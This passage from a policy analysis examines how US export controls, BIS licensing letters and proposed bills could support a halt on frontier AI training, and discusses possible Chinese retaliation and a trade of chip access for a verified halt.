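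Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies. The other was a BIS rule on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown doubts that these grounds support the order, for three reasons:

- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only model weights.
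- The order treated online access as an export, contrary to BIS's own advisory opinions. The Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if BIS clearly had this power.
- The military intelligence rule names specific countries, while the order applied to nationals of every country.

A court might have answered these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. The company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The extent of the government's power over model access therefore remains unclear.

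BIS could send the same kind of letter on the first day of a halt, telling Nvidia, AMD and the main server makers that they need a licence to supply any site used for frontier training. It could then write a general rule over the following months. Letters are quick partly because they skip the usual review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve them, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis for a letter would be firmer than it was in June, because a chip delivery is plainly an export.

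The letter to Anthropic restricted access to finished models and did not forbid training. It could still have disrupted research, because it kept foreign employees away from the models for two weeks. A government might want to slow American developers this way without waiting for Congress, but such an order would risk another lawsuit, and a company with enough American staff could keep training.

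Members of both parties disliked how the government had acted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Kessler, by contrast, said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. He also told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", so he is unlikely to write a worldwide licensing system.

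### Export provisions in the halt bills

Of the two Sanders bills, only the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced on 25 March 2026, contains a definite export ban. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, describes the ban as covering hardware for AI data centres or for training or running AI models at scale. That is much broader than a halt on frontier training requires, because it would also deny foreign hospitals and banks the chips to run existing models.

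The ban exempts countries with certain legal protections. According to the condition quoted in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a country would need laws that protect humanity from AI safety concerns and existential risks, and that also protect workers and the environment. The exemption does not require the country's developers to have stopped training, so a government could pass the required laws and let training continue. A government that had banned frontier training might still lose access to chips because of its labour law.

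The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act matches the aim of a halt more closely, but the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office mentions export controls only in general terms. The provision could still matter in court because it would make preventing superintelligence an official foreign policy, which would strengthen the best legal ground for denying chips to allies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that the sponsors had not released the full text and that the bill's support was unclear.

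The bills more likely to pass target only rivals. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law the ban on selling the most capable AI chips to foreign adversaries (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS could no longer relax the ban by changing its own rules, as it did for the H200. This would make the controls on China more dependable during a halt, but it would add no controls on France or Japan.

### What a halt order would have to add

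The present rules apply to developers based on their nationality, but a halt would need rules based on what developers are doing. The table lists the main gaps.

| Who could keep training | Present US rule | What a halt would need |
|---|---|---|
| A French or Japanese developer buying chips | No licence | A licence for any chips intended for frontier training, with a presumption of denial |
| The same developer renting chips | No licence, because the limits apply only to customers from D:5 countries and Macau | The same limits for every customer |
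| An American company's data centre abroad | No licence in most friendly countries, and an exemption in the five countries with a high diversion risk | A training ban that covers US companies and the foreign companies they control |
| American engineers working for a foreign developer | No general restriction on commercial AI work | A licence requirement for helping with frontier training |
| A foreign developer with enough chips already | No control while the owner and use stay the same | The consent of the developer's government |

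For the first two, BIS could adapt the November 2026 rule, which already makes a chip's intended use a reason to require a licence. BIS could change the rule to cover anyone training a model above a set size, instead of Chinese-headquartered customers. It could also require buyers to declare their largest planned training run, so that sellers could not claim ignorance.

The limit would have to be low, because Anthropic has trained frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP and recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10^25. About 3,700 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Their combined TPP is 3,700 × 15,824 ≈ 59 million, nearly five times the threshold in the November rule, so BIS could cover a single site of this size without changing the threshold.

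American staff are harder to control. The Export Control Reform Act lets the president control the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, but only those related to listed subjects, such as missiles, nuclear and chemical weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. In October 2022, BIS used this power to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China. It could probably also stop them from supporting Chinese AI developers with military ties. The law would not cover an American who joined a commercial developer in Paris unless Congress added frontier training to the list.

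Congress could extend a halt to American companies' foreign sites by copying the provision in its Iran sanctions that has covered foreign subsidiaries of US companies since 2012. Without such a provision, a halted developer could have a subsidiary in Ireland do the work.

Allied governments would have to help with all of this. BIS could threaten France, Japan or the Netherlands with the penalties it has announced for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, but that would endanger the cooperation that the controls on China depend on. The Dutch government has already called US control over ASML's sales unacceptable.

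Washington would have a better argument during a halt than it had for the AI Diffusion Rule, because it would be asking allies to accept a restriction that already bound American companies. In 2025, it asked other countries to accept limits on compute while American companies trained as much as they liked. Allies would also lose little at first, since few of their developers are close to the frontier, though they would lose more in a long halt.

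### Does slowing down require denying China chips?

In a September essay that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead, which Amodei fears for two reasons. Chinese developers might take the risks with poorly controlled AI that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

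If Amodei is right, each month that chip controls delay China gives US developers another month to spend on safety. This argument supports the speed limit Amodei wants better than it supports a full halt, because a halt would eventually use up any lead.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never shows why a lead in AI would bring military domination. To build drones, either country would need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as a better model, and a lead of a few months might disappear with the next release.

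This is a fair objection to Amodei's second reason, but it doesn't address the first. If US developers had stopped because the next generation of models might escape control, a Chinese developer that built one would endanger everyone, regardless of China's capacity to make drones. The case for denial during a halt is therefore strongest when the danger comes from the model itself.

Bauschard's other objection is more serious for a halt. A large American lead might reassure Washington but could look like "a closing window" to Beijing. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. A war over Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips and end any prospect of a joint halt.

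A halt could easily fail to calm these fears in Beijing, even though US developers would no longer be racing ahead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Halted companies would keep their chips and could restart training within days. If Washington tightened export controls at the same time, it would be asking China to stay in second place while US companies paused. Chinese officials would have good reason to want proof that the halt was real. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could supply some of it, if China trusted them or could send its own.

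Chinese ministries have not publicly complained in these terms. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction here means using American law to govern dealings between other countries. A worldwide ban on chips for frontier training would do this on a much larger scale.

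The evidence on whether controls rule out cooperation is mixed. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Controls on Nvidia's best chips were in force at the time, so they did not prevent a modest agreement. Two months later, China's commerce ministry complained that the new rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. Resentment over chips could matter far more for a joint halt than for a hotline, because a halt would require China to give up the chance of overtaking the United States.

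Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes tighter controls, arguing that selling American chips to China keeps it dependent on them. In a halt, a country that relied on Nvidia would have more to lose when the United States cut off its supply, but the chips it had already bought would keep working.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The charge has some merit when a slowdown comes with chip controls, because halted American companies could keep selling their existing models while the government kept new foreign rivals from catching up. A halt law could partly address the objection by letting smaller developers train up to the level where the leaders stopped, but that would also put more companies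 close to dangerous capabilities.

### How China could retaliate

China responded to the November rule the day after BIS released it. Its commerce ministry said it would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also that it hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so it may have been partly an opening position.

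Minerals are China's strongest means of retaliation. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, and produces almost all of its gallium, which goes into some kinds of chips. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025, it announced that foreign-made goods would need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule, and it set case-by-case review for materials used to make advanced chips.

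Beijing suspended these curbs in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which Washington suspended its Entity List rule on affiliates. Both governments extended the truce in 2026. Beijing has not repealed the curbs, so it could bring them back quickly if the United States denied it chips as part of a halt.

A full halt would make one part of this threat less painful, because American developers that had stopped training would need fewer new chips and could better tolerate shortages at TSMC. Carmakers, weapons manufacturers and electronics companies would get no such relief and would press the government to give in. New mines and refineries take years to build, so mineral curbs would hurt most early in a halt, just when chip denial was meant to gain time.

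China could also pressure the allies whose help the United States needs. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. European carmakers soon warned that they might have to stop production. A Dutch government that joined a worldwide ban on chips for frontier training would have to expect similar retaliation.

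China's limits on buying American chips are a form of retaliation that would help a halt. When officials keep H200s out of Chinese data centres, Nvidia loses sales, but Chinese developers also have less compute. But Beijing might reverse this policy once a halt began, because the chips could help Chinese developers overtake American ones.

### Trading chips for a verified halt

The United States could offer to relax its export controls if China stopped frontier training and let inspectors confirm it, rather than using the controls only to hold China back. The Sanders data-centre bill contains a rough version of this bargain. Its export ban would exempt countries that have the required laws, but the bill has no provision for inspecting foreign training runs. The Export Control Reform Act would allow a better version, because carrying out international agreements is one of the purposes for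 which it permits controls.

Amodei wants to negotiate with China without making this trade. His plan calls for coordination on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The obvious reason for caution is that China could leave the halt and keep the chips. If it received a million H100-equivalents for joining and withdrew a year later, it would resume training with about 50% more compute than it has now.

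Washington could reduce that risk by offering rented compute instead of chips. Chinese companies could use American processors in third countries to run existing models, while inspectors checked that nobody used them for frontier training. This would reverse much of the November 2026 rule, but if China broke the agreement, the cloud providers could close the accounts the same day.

Beijing might not value the offer highly, given its reluctance to let in H200s. Memory and chipmaking machines would be a more attractive reward because they would help Huawei make its own chips, but Washington could not recover them if the agreement failed. If Congress passed the AI OVERWATCH Act, the president would also need new legislation to include the most capable chips in a deal.
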